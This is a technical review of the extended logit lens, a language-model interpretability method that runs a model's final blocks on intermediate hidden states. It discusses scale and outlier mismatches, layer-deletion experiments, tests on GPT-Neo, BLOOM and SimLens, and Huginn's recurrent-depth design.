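The length of a hidden state vector is also partly arbitrary. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) notes that for any positive factor, another network computes exactly the same function with its residual stream at a given layer multiplied by that factor. The plain logit lens gives the same readout for both networks because its normalisation removes the factor. The extended logit lens may give different readouts because the factor changes the size of the vector relative to the retained blocks' updates.

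A remedy that takes little compute is to rescale h_l to the typical length of h_(L−k) before running the last blocks. In the example, multiplying (2, 1) by 10 gives (20, 10), and the readout returns to A. Rescaling does not correct for missing content or drift. However, if rescaling changes the top words, the original readout depended on the length of the vector and is less trustworthy.

### Outlier dimensions

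A few coordinates of a hidden state can be far larger than the rest. Srivastava and Kanan cite earlier work that found activations more than 3,000 times the mean. These large values tend to appear at a particular layer, so a hidden state from an earlier layer may lack a large value that the last blocks have always received.

An outlier in one coordinate changes the size of all the others after normalisation. Suppose a state has 768 numbers, of which 767 have size 1 and one has size 100. Normalising divides each number by the root mean square, 3.74, which shrinks the ordinary numbers to 0.27. In a state from before the outlier appeared, all 768 numbers have size 1, and normalising leaves them unchanged. A late block run on this earlier state therefore receives the ordinary coordinates at almost four times their usual size. Rescaling the state beforehand would not help, because the normalisation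 undoes it.

Belrose and colleagues report that layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces the two outlier dimensions that dominate the covariance. Their maps also transferred worse from layers with the outliers to layers without them than in the opposite direction. Running late blocks on a very early state, which lacks the outliers, creates the same kind of mismatch. States from layers above the fourth contain the outliers, though these may differ in size. Plotting the largest coordinates of h_l next to those of h_(L−k) would reveal a mismatch before anyone interprets the words.

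Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, tested what happens when blocks receive states from the wrong depth. They made Gemma 2 2B run a range of its blocks three times in a row, so that the first block of the range received the output of the last, and tried every range. On a benchmark of ambiguous pronouns, every range lowered accuracy from 68.75%, some nearly to chance. Lys and colleagues attribute the drop to a shift in the statistics of the inputs. When they averaged the repeated states with those from an ordinary pass, accuracy recovered to 69.5% for the best range, within the margin of error of the original. This setup sends late states into earlier blocks, the reverse of the extended logit lens, and does not separate the effect of length from those of outliers or drift. Still, it shows that blocks are not interchangeable, even in a model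 that normalises the blocks' outputs as well as their inputs.

### Matching keys and values

When the last blocks run with context, the altered updates in the error have a second source. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) writes an update as F(x, u), where x is the vector at the position itself and u is a separate input containing what attention brings in from other positions. Skipping blocks can make u unusual as well as x, even if only position t changes, because the query still comes from h_l.

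The damage may be small in the middle of a model. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a second-half block at earlier positions only, the computation at later positions hardly changed, which suggests that late blocks make little use of what other late blocks computed at earlier positions. The exceptions were a few layers at the very top, which may well be among the blocks that the extended logit lens retains.

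A lone vector avoids this mismatch, but only by forcing every attention head onto a single position.

### Pre-LayerNorm

The algebra above assumes that each block only adds to the residual stream. A post-LayerNorm model also normalises the stream after each addition, so h_L is not h_l plus a sum of updates, and skipping a block also skips its normalisations. The length of the hidden state is less of a concern in these models because every state has just been normalised, but there is less reason to expect one layer's coordinates to carry over to another. Belrose and colleagues therefore designed their method mainly for pre-LayerNorm models, which they consider more clearly iterative.

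Normalising each part's output as well, as Gemma 2 does, leaves the sum intact. Srivastava and Kanan describe two newer designs that change it. Hyper-Connections replace the single stream with several parallel ones, and Attention Residuals replace the plain sum with a learned combination of earlier layers. For models like these, it is unclear what to feed into the last block, because the researcher would have to supply several vectors and h_l is only one of them.

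### Translating a state or computing an answer

Even if the layers matched perfectly, people would still disagree about whether a readout should include extra blocks. The argument for including them is that a middle layer may contain a word in a form that the unembedding cannot decode, and a block may convert the word into a form that the unembedding can decode. Lu and colleagues tried Huginn's two output blocks for this reason, calling them "a more expressive decoder" that might give more faithful results.

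A more expressive decoder can also produce an answer that the state did not contain. Merullo and colleagues found that a single feed-forward network in GPT-2 medium turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". If the decoder retained the block containing that network, it would produce "Warsaw" from a state that contained only "Poland", and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had already worked out the answer at that layer.

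Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, chose the plain logit lens over the tuned lens out of a similar concern. They wanted to know whether models need more layers for harder problems, and tested this with short family stories. For example, Michael has a son called John and John has a sister named Elizabeth, so Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. Harder stories chain up to ten relations. They said they wanted to measure how close each state is to one from which the answer can be read directly, "rather than what it would become after further processing". This reason applies even more strongly to the extended logit lens, which does process the state further. If the last blocks could combine "son" and "sister" into "daughter", the answer would appear in the readout too early, perhaps only for the easy stories, which would distort the comparison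 between easy and hard stories.

The last blocks can also make an answer harder to see. In almost all the models Curth and colleagues tested, the total probability of family words peaked before the end and fell in the final layers. Phi-4-Reasoning answered up to half of the ten-relation stories correctly at intermediate layers but only 10% at the output, where its top token was often a blank to fill in. The researchers suspect the prompt format partly caused this. Even if so, a readout that keeps those layers might return the blank and miss the relation.

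Others argue that the plain logit lens, which relies on a bare unembedding, misses content held in different coordinates. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) decoded what individual units write into the stream. In the middle layers, the raw unembedding was right only 5 to 8% of the time, and a trained linear map raised this to 30 to 36%. The mechanism that completes "best" with "worst" became visible only at layers 9 to 11 with the raw unembedding, but six layers earlier with the trained map.

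But the trained map may supply some of that content. A linear map cannot retrieve information from the context, but it can learn to send the direction for "Poland" to the one for "Warsaw" if the two regularly occur together. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that tuned-lens readouts tend to "skip to the answer" in early layers and miss the intermediate concepts. The extended logit lens has no fitted map, but its blocks were trained to predict the next token, so it may well have a similar tendency.

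The same paper introduces the Jacobian lens, which replaces all remaining blocks with their average linear effect over many texts. Averaging is meant to isolate what a vector generally disposes the model to say from how the model uses that vector in a particular prompt. Any measurement on a single prompt, including running the real blocks, would mix the two.

How much a bare unembedding misses seems to vary by case. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, had DeepSeek V3 add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of two elements, with a row of meaningless dots between the question and the answer. They looked for the two numbers and their sum with both the plain logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The first number ranked first among whole numbers in 78.7% of examples with the plain lens and 77.5% with the Jacobian lens. The second did so in 57.8% and 59.8%, and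 the sum in 88.5% and 88.1%. Each value also peaked at the same layer and position under both lenses, so the Jacobian lens's correction for later layers gained almost nothing. However, the peaks were at layers 50, 51 and 59, near the model's output at layer 60, and the plain logit lens is most likely to work in these late layers.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined methods in which one language model describes another's hidden states in words, and found that on some tasks the descriptions added nothing beyond what the describing model could get from the original input text. One or two final blocks are far less capable than a whole language model, but when they run with context, they too can get an answer from the input instead of from the vector.

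Translation and computation can't be sharply separated, because a block that translates is also computing. An ordinary run can help show which is more likely. If the plain logit lens already ranks the word first at h_(L−k), just before the retained blocks, the model doesn't normally need those blocks to produce it, and finding the word earlier with their help looks more like translation. If the word first reaches the top rank inside the retained blocks, they have probably just done their usual computation on an earlier state.

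## Experiments that remove or skip layers

Running the last blocks on the hidden states of all positions together gives the same output as deleting the skipped blocks from the model. For example, deleting a single block i is the readout with l = i − 1 and k = L − i. Researchers have run many deletion experiments, mostly to shrink models or find out what each layer does, and have in effect tried many settings of this version of the lens.

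Researchers scored the shortened models on ordinary text, on benchmarks or against the full model's output. A good score means that the late blocks could work with the earlier states. A bad score means either that the late blocks couldn't process the states or that the states did not yet contain what the skipped blocks would have added. Only the first explanation is evidence against the lens.

### Deleting one block

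Belrose and colleagues replaced each of Pythia 6.9B's 32 blocks in turn with one that passes its input on unchanged, then measured the loss on held-out text from the Pile, Pythia's training dataset. Only the first block was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised the loss. Earlier research had found the same pattern in ResNets, which are image networks with residual connections, but Belrose and colleagues knew of no one who had tried it on transformers. Deleting block 31 is the same as applying the k = 1 lens to h_30, so the last block still worked well when given a state from one layer too early.

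They also tested a possible reason for this robustness. If every block changes the hidden state in a direction that lowers the loss, removing one block should do little harm. At every layer of Pythia 6.9B, the update pointed at least slightly in such a direction at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak, with an absolute cosine similarity never above 0.05, but far stronger than expected by chance in a space with over eight million dimensions.

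Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran a broader version of this experiment on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 blocks, using a million tokens of the Pile. They tested deleting each block and, separately, swapping each pair of adjacent blocks. Away from the ends of the model, these changes preserved 72 to 95% of the original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Swapping did less damage than deleting, so a block can still contribute something useful when its input comes from the wrong depth.

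Changing the first block made the predictions extremely uncertain. Lad and colleagues think this block acts as an extension of the embedding. Swapping the last two blocks had a similar effect in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is more robust because it was trained with dropout, which encourages redundancy, and because each of its blocks has fewer parameters, but they could not separate the two causes. They also report that removing the final block breaks the model, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly imperceptible effect in Pythia 6.9B.

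### Deleting many blocks

The extended logit lens usually skips more than one block. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) removed runs of blocks from the middle of the 32-block Llama2-7B, keeping about as many at the end as at the beginning. They rescaled scores on five benchmarks so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the full model's performance. The median score fell gradually as they removed more blocks. The 13B and 70B models followed similar curves when plotted against the share of blocks removed. Scores on maths word problems and science questions fell fastest.

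In this symmetric design, a longer gap means both an earlier source layer and fewer retained blocks, so the curves cannot show which of the two does the damage. Some of the other variants are more informative about how blocks handle unfamiliar inputs:

- Running the middle blocks in reverse or random order worked better than skipping them.
- Giving all the middle blocks the same early state and averaging their results also beat skipping. Feeding the average back through them, for three passes in total, helped further, which suggests that some blocks contribute only once others have prepared their input.
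- Replacing the middle blocks with copies of the centre one was the worst variant of all, and much worse than skipping.

The last result shows that a wrong update can do more harm than a missing one. Adding blocks to the plain logit lens carries the same risk. Averaging also made the model worse at maths. In one example, the altered model set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated 16.50 × 3 as 50.50.

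Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, chose which run of blocks to delete by comparing the hidden states before and after it. Their measure was the angle between the two vectors at the last token of a text, as a fraction of 180 degrees:

d = arccos(cosine similarity) / π

Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 have an angular distance of 0.14, and perpendicular vectors have a distance of 0.5. For each number of blocks to delete, the run of consecutive blocks with the smallest average distance was removed.

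On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy stayed nearly flat as more consecutive blocks were removed, then dropped sharply to the 25% expected from guessing. Llama-2 models reached this drop after losing about 45 to 55% of their blocks, Mistral-7B after 35%, Phi-2 after 25% and the Qwen family after 20%. A short round of finetuning, which Gromov and colleagues call healing, moved these thresholds only slightly.

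They also tried a simpler rule on Llama-2-70B, which deletes the n blocks just before the last one. This is the extended logit lens with k = 1 and l = L − n − 1. Without healing, the loss rose very rapidly even when few blocks were missing, and accuracy on MMLU and on a yes/no reading test soon approached chance. Deleting the same number of blocks by the angle rule did much less damage. If the angle rule picks a different run of blocks and still spares the last block, that run must end earlier, which leaves at least two blocks after the gap. This comparison is the best evidence from deletion experiments that k = 1 can be a poor choice.

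After healing, the two rules performed about equally well. Gromov and colleagues conclude that finetuning repairs the mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap and does not teach the model new knowledge. If so, the states before the gap already contained much of what the benchmarks required, but in a form the last block could not use. The finetuning also adjusted other blocks, however, so the improvement does not prove that the last block was the only problem.

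MMLU scores understate the damage from removing layers, because the model only has to rank the right option above three others, whereas a user of the lens reads the top of a ranking of the entire vocabulary. On maths word problems and a test of common-sense sentence completion, Llama-2-70B got worse as soon as any blocks were removed, even when they were chosen by the angle rule. After healing, the loss on ordinary text also rose steadily as more blocks were removed.

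### Why single deletions don't predict larger gaps

Almost any single block of Pythia 6.9B can be removed without much harm, but no model works with all its blocks removed. When one block is missing, the others still perform most of the computation and may partly compensate for the loss. A readout from the middle of an 80-block model that runs only the final block (k = 1) skips 39 blocks and leaves only one to compensate.

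Removing several layers together can also do less damage than the sum of removing each one alone. *Accordion* (2026) tested a model that runs some of its layers a second time. Removing the second-pass updates of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the loss by a total of 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token, but removing all three together raised it by only 8.07. For all the second-pass updates, the sum of the individual effects was 53.30 and the joint effect was 13.38. Perhaps these updates depend on one another, so that losing one makes the others less useful. The figures may not apply to ordinary models, which run each layer only once, but they are a good reason to measure the effect of skipping all the layers in a gap together instead of adding up the effects of single deletions.

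### What the early and late halves do

Csordás and colleagues studied how blocks depend on each other, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths word problems. They first ran a prompt normally and recorded every block's update. Then they ran it again with block s skipped and compared the updates of each later block i:

change = ‖u_i − u′_i‖ / ‖u_i‖

Here u_i is the normal update and u′_i is the update after the skip. They took the largest value over all positions and prompts instead of the average, because a block may only rarely need another block's output.

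This ratio also helps judge the lens. Skipping a block replaces its update with zero, which gives a ratio of 1. Running the block therefore brings its update closer to normal than skipping it only if the ratio is below 1. In the earlier example with a normal update of (0, 3), the helpful response has a ratio of 0.33 and the harmful one has a ratio of 1.41. The ratio is calculated for one block at a time, so it does not account for errors that cancel between blocks.

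To isolate how skipping block s affects later tokens, Csordás and colleagues picked a random position in the text, skipped the block only up to that position, and measured changes only after it. Any effect they measured must have reached the later tokens through attention.

Skipping a block in the second half of the model changed the updates made by later blocks much less than skipping one in the first half. Yet the second-half blocks mattered about as much as the others for the prediction at the current position, but had little influence on predictions at later positions. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second-half blocks work largely independently to refine the next-token prediction. *Write Back the Δ* (2026), in a short review of this literature, also warns that a layer with a small contribution may still compute something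 useful.

For a source layer in the second half, the retained blocks' updates are therefore probably fairly close to normal. But the skipped blocks' updates are still missing, and they matter for the prediction, so a readout from such a layer may be incomplete even if it is undistorted.

Csordás and colleagues also looked for direct dependencies by subtracting one block's update from the input of only one later block. They found scattered pairs of blocks, often far apart, where the later block depended strongly on the earlier one. If the lens keeps the later block of such a pair but skips the earlier one, the later block's update could be badly wrong even when most of the other retained blocks work normally.

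A third test replaced the hidden state at one position and layer with an average state. On an arithmetic problem, this affected the answer when the layer was in the first half of the model but hardly at all when it was in the second, so by then the later positions had apparently already received the information they use. That would help when running the last blocks in context, because they would have little left to retrieve from other positions. In GPT-2 small, however, the tenth of twelve blocks brings in most of the information that favours "Mary" in the sentence about John and Mary.

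Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated these tests on Qwen2.5 models with 28 to 64 blocks and again found that late blocks had less influence. They located the transition in three ways: where updates begin to strengthen the residual stream instead of erasing it, where the plain logit lens's KL divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum, and where the lens's top five tokens start to overlap substantially with the model's. For Qwen2.5-32B on sentence completion, these points were at 69%, 95% and 97% of the depth. The researchers acknowledge that the measures can be unstable. For one 1.5B model, the KL measure placed the transition at 75%, 7% and 89% of the depth on three tasks.

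The division into halves does not hold for every model. In Qwen 3 32B, Csordás and colleagues found that each early block made little use of what the others had computed at earlier positions. The model combined information from those positions only around layer 40, mostly through a single block. A hidden state from before that point may contain little of the context, even if the last blocks can process it well.

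Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, applied the skipping test to seven families of protein models, which process amino acids instead of words. Late blocks mostly had weak effects on other positions, and in several families this pattern was clearer in larger models. In one model, ESM3, the earliest blocks had the weakest effects.

### Does difficulty change the picture?

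Csordás and colleagues found no sign that harder questions take more layers. If they did, a source layer that works for an easy question might be too early for a hard one. For 20 problems at each difficulty level, they calculated the average depth of the blocks that influenced later tokens, weighting each block by the size of its influence. This average did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine. Hu and colleagues also found little difference between sentence completion, school maths and competition maths, or between ordinary models and those trained for long reasoning.

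Curth and colleagues partly disagree. They tested models on family stories whose difficulty varies only with the number of relations, and the answer is always a single token. With the plain logit lens, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones in Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most smaller models showed no such difference. They suspect that Hu and colleagues missed the effect by defining difficulty loosely and averaging over many tokens.

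After Curth and colleagues finetuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, family words became readable at much earlier layers, and harder stories took more layers, especially in larger models. When they finetuned only the attention parts with a lighter method, the readouts stayed close to those of the original models. A source layer that suits a base model may therefore not suit a heavily finetuned version.

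The controlled design makes the evidence from Curth and colleagues more relevant to the lens, which also reads one token at a time. But that evidence covers only one kind of puzzle, and the effect in ordinary pretrained models was limited.

### Averages and single tokens

A shortened model that agrees with the original on 95% of tokens will differ from it at about one position, on average, in a text with 17 positions. At 72% agreement, it will differ at about five. The agreement rate doesn't show which positions differ, and a researcher is likely to be interested in the hardest ones. For example, deleting block 10 of GPT-2 small might barely change its average score on ordinary text but still remove most of its preference for "Mary" over "John", unless other blocks compensate.

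Lad and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over many tokens may hide effects on particular kinds of token. Averaging can also create false patterns. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) examined why some types of text appear to depend more than others on certain depths. In its main case, the apparent difference came from how many whitespace tokens each text contained. Excluding whitespace reversed every positive overall result in the settings the study rated as medium or high risk. A deletion curve for a whole dataset may therefore be a poor guide to the effect on a name or a number at one position.

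### Choosing l and k

The first few layers are a poor source of hidden states for this method, because deleting even one early block can do great damage. If the state comes from about the middle of the model or later, the retained blocks are more likely to work normally, at least in models like Llama 3.1 70B. But the plain logit lens also improves with depth, so the extended version is least needed at the depths where it is most reliable. In Qwen2.5-32B, the most promising range may be between about 69% and 95% of the depth, after the updates have changed character but before the plain readout resembles the output.

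The last layer should normally be kept. Gromov and colleagues found that sequences of consecutive layers that included it changed the hidden state the most, and Sun and colleagues found that its output looks different from that of the middle layers. Pythia models of every size had one distinctive final layer and Llama2-7B had two, so running the last one or two layers (k = 1 or 2) would cover them.

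A larger k skips fewer layers but adds more computation to the readout. Lad and colleagues found that neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens were most common around 85% of the way through the model, which would be around block 27 in a 32-block model. Neurons that lower those scores were most common in the last few layers. With k = 1, the readout mostly applies the final suppression to a state that has not yet been through the main stage of prediction. With k = 6, the readout includes that stage, but those blocks may have computed the top word themselves.

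There is no safe number of blocks to skip. Models collapsed on MMLU once 20 to 55% of their blocks were removed, but that range is at best a loose upper limit because it comes from carefully chosen runs and an easy measure. A researcher can instead compute, for the token being read, the ratio for each retained block and the angle between h_l and h_(L−k). A ratio near or above 1 is a reason to leave that block out or choose a later source layer. A small angle is encouraging, but it doesn't account for differences in length between the two vectors.

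Varying k also helps. From h_20 in a 32-block model, k = 1, 2, 4 and 8 skip 11, 10, 8 and 4 blocks. A word that ranks high at all four settings, but not with control vectors, is a much better candidate for something the state already contained than a word that appears only at k = 8. At that setting, the readout runs eight of the twelve remaining blocks, which could have produced the word themselves.

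## Tests on ordinary language models

Deletion experiments measure how well a shortened model does on text or benchmarks, but very few people have used the last block to read hidden states and then evaluated the readout itself. Most of the evidence comes from one notebook and one paper, both prompted by the trouble with GPT-Neo.

### GPT-Neo and the 2021 notebook

In May 2021, nostalgebraist added a note to *interpreting GPT* announcing a new notebook that tried the logit lens on more models. These had 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters and included CTRL and GPT-Neo, a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI released that year. The plain lens had worked reasonably well on GPT-2 models of several sizes, but it was nearly useless on GPT-Neo. With the smallest GPT-Neo model, it gave extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last, and its results on the larger ones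 were only slightly better.

The note reports that the new decoder, which included the last block, "dramatically helps with interpreting some models", but doesn't name the models or give figures.

Belrose and colleagues tested this k = 1 version, LayerNorm[h_l + F_L(h_l)] W_U, in 2023 and called it "only partially successful". In their example, they ran GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 blocks, on an excerpt from the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and printed the top token at each layer and position. Even with the last block retained, they found nothing interpretable before layer 21 (their numbering of hidden states differs slightly from the one used here, so this may be off by one). The tuned lens, which also kept the last block here, gave interpretable tokens at earlier layers.

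The two verdicts are compatible because nostalgebraist compared the new decoder with the plain lens, whereas Belrose and colleagues compared it with the tuned lens. Going from nonsense almost everywhere to sensible words in the last third of the model is a large improvement but still only a partial success.

Belrose and colleagues kept the last block in all their GPT-Neo tests, so their results show how far the extended lens falls short but not how much the block contributed. The plain lens can also partly read some late layers of the larger GPT-Neo models, so it is hard to tell how much of the success after layer 21 is due to the extra block without a plain readout of the same excerpt.

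### Measuring bias

Looking at top tokens is a loose test, so Belrose and colleagues also measured the readout's bias, which is the KL divergence between the model's average probabilities and the readout's:

bias(l) = Σ_v p(v) log₂(p(v) / q_l(v))

Here p(v) is the probability the model gives to token v, averaged over all positions in a large sample of text, and q_l(v) is the same average for the readout at layer l.

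Each bit is a factor of two, so with a bias of 4 to 5 bits on GPT-Neo-2.7B, the readout typically underestimates the probability of the tokens the model favours by a factor of 16 to 32. The 0.0068-bit difference between Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B corresponds to a factor of only about 1.005.

Bias differs from lack of information. Suppose the only tokens are A and B, and the model gives A 90% on one prompt and 10% on another. A readout that gives A 50% both times has zero bias but doesn't distinguish the prompts. A readout that gives A 60% and then 2% does distinguish them, even though it has a bias of about 0.11 bits. Comparing a biased lens's readouts with a control can therefore still be informative.

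The bias does set a minimum for the error, however. KL divergence is convex, so its mean over individual positions can't be smaller than the divergence between the averaged distributions. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the readout must therefore differ from the model's output by an average of at least 4 to 5 bits per token.

### Layers as changing beliefs

nostalgebraist described the logit lens as focusing on what GPT "believes" after each step. Belrose and colleagues object that biased readouts from successive layers can't be interpreted as a model updating its beliefs, because a rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a direction that anyone can predict beforehand. If an agent expects to become more confident, it should already be more confident.

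They explain this in terms of betting. Suppose the readout at layer 15 gives " the" an average probability of 0.2%, while the final output gives it 5%, which matches how often it comes next. At layer 15's odds, a ticket that pays one dollar if the next token is " the" costs 0.2 cents but is worth 5 cents on average. Anyone who knows about the bias can keep buying tickets and expect to profit without limit.

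If the probability of " the" rises from 0.2% to 5% across the later blocks on average over all text, the same rise on a particular prompt is no evidence that those blocks responded to anything specific to that prompt. A rise is informative only if it differs from the token's average rise, which a researcher can find by averaging the readouts at each layer over many prompts.

This argument doesn't show that GPT-Neo itself is irrational, because most of the extended lens's bias seems to come from how it decodes the hidden states. The tuned lens had much lower bias on the same states with the same last block. Zero bias also wouldn't prove that a sequence of readouts shows beliefs, since the useless readout in the example above has zero bias too.

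### BLOOM with and without the last block

Belrose and colleagues ran their tests both with and without the last block only for BLOOM 560M, a small model from a multilingual family released in 2022. The plain lens fails on BLOOM in an unusual way. At more than half of the layers, its top token is often the input token itself, so for the input "store" it predicts "store" as the next token. OPT 125M, a small model from Meta, has the same problem. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* later summarised these results as the logit lens failing entirely on BLOOM and OPT, a stronger claim than the original, which was that the lens struggled with BLOOM and OPT 125M.

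Belrose and colleagues measured perplexity at each layer of BLOOM 560M for the logit lens and the tuned lens, each with and without the last block. They used text from the Pile because BLOOM's validation data was not public. The tuned lens had substantially lower perplexity than the logit lens both with and without the block, so they called it "an independent and complementary proposal" to retaining the block. They plot the perplexities without listing values, and draw no conclusion about how much the block alone helped the logit lens.

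So the one published comparison with and without the block mainly supports the tuned lens. Perplexity is also a harsh measure here, because a constant preference for the wrong tokens raises it at every position, even if a researcher could remove that preference by subtracting the readout of an average state.

### Why the last block might help some models more than others

Nobody seems to have tested why the last block would rescue GPT-Neo and not another family, so the explanations here are conjecture.

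Models may differ in where they convert the residual stream into a form that the unembedding can decode. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that only the last layers have to align with the unembedding, but the number of these layers could vary. If the last block does nearly all the conversion, running only that block (k = 1) may be enough. If the last five blocks share the work, running only the final one leaves most of the conversion undone, and that block may not work properly without the other four.

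The smallest GPT-Neo looks like the first kind of model. The plain lens fails on every state up to and including the input to the last block, yet the model's output is fine, so the last block must make the state readable. But this shows only what the block does with its normal input. It may do something different with a state from ten layers earlier, which would fit the failure before layer 21 in the 2.7B model.

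Another possible cause is a large constant in the residual stream. In the smallest GPT-Neo, all the token embeddings are nearly the same vector, since their average length is 11.4 and their mean has length 11. GPT-Neo uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and decoding an embedding directly gives the same token for every input. If this constant is still present in the middle layers, it would favour the same few tokens at every position. Running the last block could then help a great deal if that block normally cancels the constant. If earlier blocks normally cancel it, the extended lens skips them and the constant remains. The bias of GPT-Neo-2.7B suggests that some such constant does remain, although the embedding measurements come from a smaller model in the family.

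BLOOM's repetition of the input may have a related explanation. The hidden state includes the original embedding, and a model that embeds and unembeds with the same matrix tends to decode that part as the input token. But GPT-2 also shares the matrix, and nostalgebraist found that its early readouts almost never look like the input, so sharing can't fully explain the repetition. Perhaps GPT-2's first block overwrites the embedding while BLOOM's blocks remove it gradually. In that case, running one final block on a middle-layer state would probably remove too little of the embedding.

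In GPT-2 itself, there is much less for the block to correct. Belrose and colleagues left it out for GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and GPT-NeoX-20B, so most of their logit lens results are for k = 0.

### Running all the remaining blocks on two tokens

The closest recent work on ordinary models changes the context instead of skipping blocks. *SimLens* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) takes the hidden states of only the prompt's first and last tokens at layer l and runs all the remaining blocks on them (k = L − l in the notation used here). With the full context, this would exactly reproduce the original forward pass, but here the remaining blocks cannot attend to the other positions.

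Researchers tested this method on questions with one-token answers: ARC (multiple-choice science questions), BoolQ (yes/no questions) and HeadQA (healthcare exam questions). The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers had first adapted them to the tasks with a light form of finetuning.

In the ARC results for the older models, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, accuracy with the two-token readout rose above chance at layer 14 and reached the full model's level by layer 18. Accuracy with the plain logit lens began to rise only at layer 21 and stayed lower until layer 28. Ma and colleagues also tried leaving out the first token, so that a single vector ran through all the remaining blocks. This readout reached the full model's accuracy only after layer 20. The single vector therefore contains enough information for the later blocks to produce the answer, but the readout works better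 with the first token present, probably because attention heads normally direct their spare attention to that token.

Averaged over the three tasks and two older models, the two-token readout got 68.4% at its best layer, and the plain lens got 25.2% at the same layer. This comparison favors the new method because Ma and colleagues chose the layer where it did best. The gap was largest for LLaMA-7B on BoolQ, where the two-token readout got 84.9% at layer 16 and the plain lens got 0.0%. Guessing between yes and no would do far better than zero, so the plain lens must have ranked some other token first. Part of the extra blocks' contribution there may have been just to make the output a yes or a no.

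On three newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, Ma and colleagues scored only the allowed answers. When each method used its own best layer, the differences shrank to between −1.1 and +0.7 percentage points. The two-token readout still had a large advantage at earlier layers, with a lead of 14.8 points on ARC at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B and 39.6 points at layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They therefore claim that their method reads answers earlier, but not that it is always more accurate.

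In one case the readout beat the model's own output. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.0% in an ordinary run and 72.1% when only two tokens continued from layer 18. The same blocks ran both times, so the difference probably comes from what they attend to in the rest of the prompt. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results may exaggerate the gap, but the comparison still suggests that giving the last blocks more context won't always improve a readout.

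These experiments don't show whether the blocks translate an answer or compute it. By layer 18, the two states may already contain the chosen option in a form the unembedding can't decode, or they may contain information from which the next 14 blocks compute it. Ma and colleagues favour the first explanation because, on ARC, a trained linear classifier found information about the answer much earlier than the logit lens did. However, this doesn't show that the later blocks use that information.

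The model's own blocks have a clear practical advantage because they carry over to new tasks without training. A tuned lens trained on ARC reached at most 52.6% on BoolQ, compared with 84.9% for the two-token readout. The gap was much smaller on HeadQA, at 42.9% against 43.6%, although Ma and colleagues say the tuned lens performed well below their method on both tasks. The extra computation is also small, averaging about 0.5% of a full run.

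### The missing comparison for larger k

*SimLens* skips no blocks, and the GPT-Neo and BLOOM tests keep at most one final block. No study published by late 2026 seems to have skipped blocks in an ordinary language model, run two or more final blocks, and evaluated the result as a readout. Lu and colleagues run two, but on a recurrent-depth model. Recent work on ordinary models often runs no final blocks, as in the plain logit lens that Curth and colleagues chose in 2026. The deletion experiments include many suitable combinations of l and k, but don't compare the shortened model's predictions with a plain readout of the same state.

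GPT-Neo-2.7B would be a good model to test first because bias measurements for k = 1 already exist. At layer 16, k = 2 would add block 31 to the readout. If the bias then fell from over 4 bits to nearly zero, the absence of that block would explain most of the bias. A slow decline as k increased would suggest that the cause is spread over many of the skipped blocks. The same runs on BLOOM could show whether the input token disappears from the readout at a particular block or fades gradually. The researcher would need to repeat the runs on both models with control vectors, since a larger k can also lower the bias by letting more of the model compute its usual output.

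## Tests on models with a separate output stage

The last block of an ordinary language model is not trained on middle-layer states, which may partly explain why the method failed on the earlier layers of GPT-Neo. A few models have an output stage that works on states from many depths. The most studied is Huginn-3.5B, a recurrent-depth transformer that passes its hidden states through the same group of blocks several times before it predicts a token.

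### How Huginn works

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight blocks, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divide into three groups. Two opening blocks, the prelude, turn the text into a table of vectors e. Four recurrent blocks, R1 to R4, then run in order as many times as the user chooses. Two closing blocks, the coda, process the result before the final normalisation and the unembedding. If s_j is the table of states after j passes through the recurrent blocks, then:

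s_0 = random noise

s_j = R(e, s_(j−1))

logits = Norm(C(s_r)) W_U

Here R is one pass through R1 to R4, C is the coda and r is the number of passes. At the start of each pass, a learned matrix merges e with the state from the previous pass, so the input text re-enters the loop every time.

Huginn also normalises the residual stream itself, twice in every block and again at the end of each pass. As in post-LayerNorm models, this makes the length of an early state less of a concern, but it also gives less reason to expect different blocks to share a basis.

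Geiping and colleagues drew the number of passes, r, at random for each training sequence from a skewed distribution with a mean of 32 (Wang and Reid, 2026, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*). They computed the loss on the coda's output after r passes, so the coda learned to handle R4's output from many different depths.

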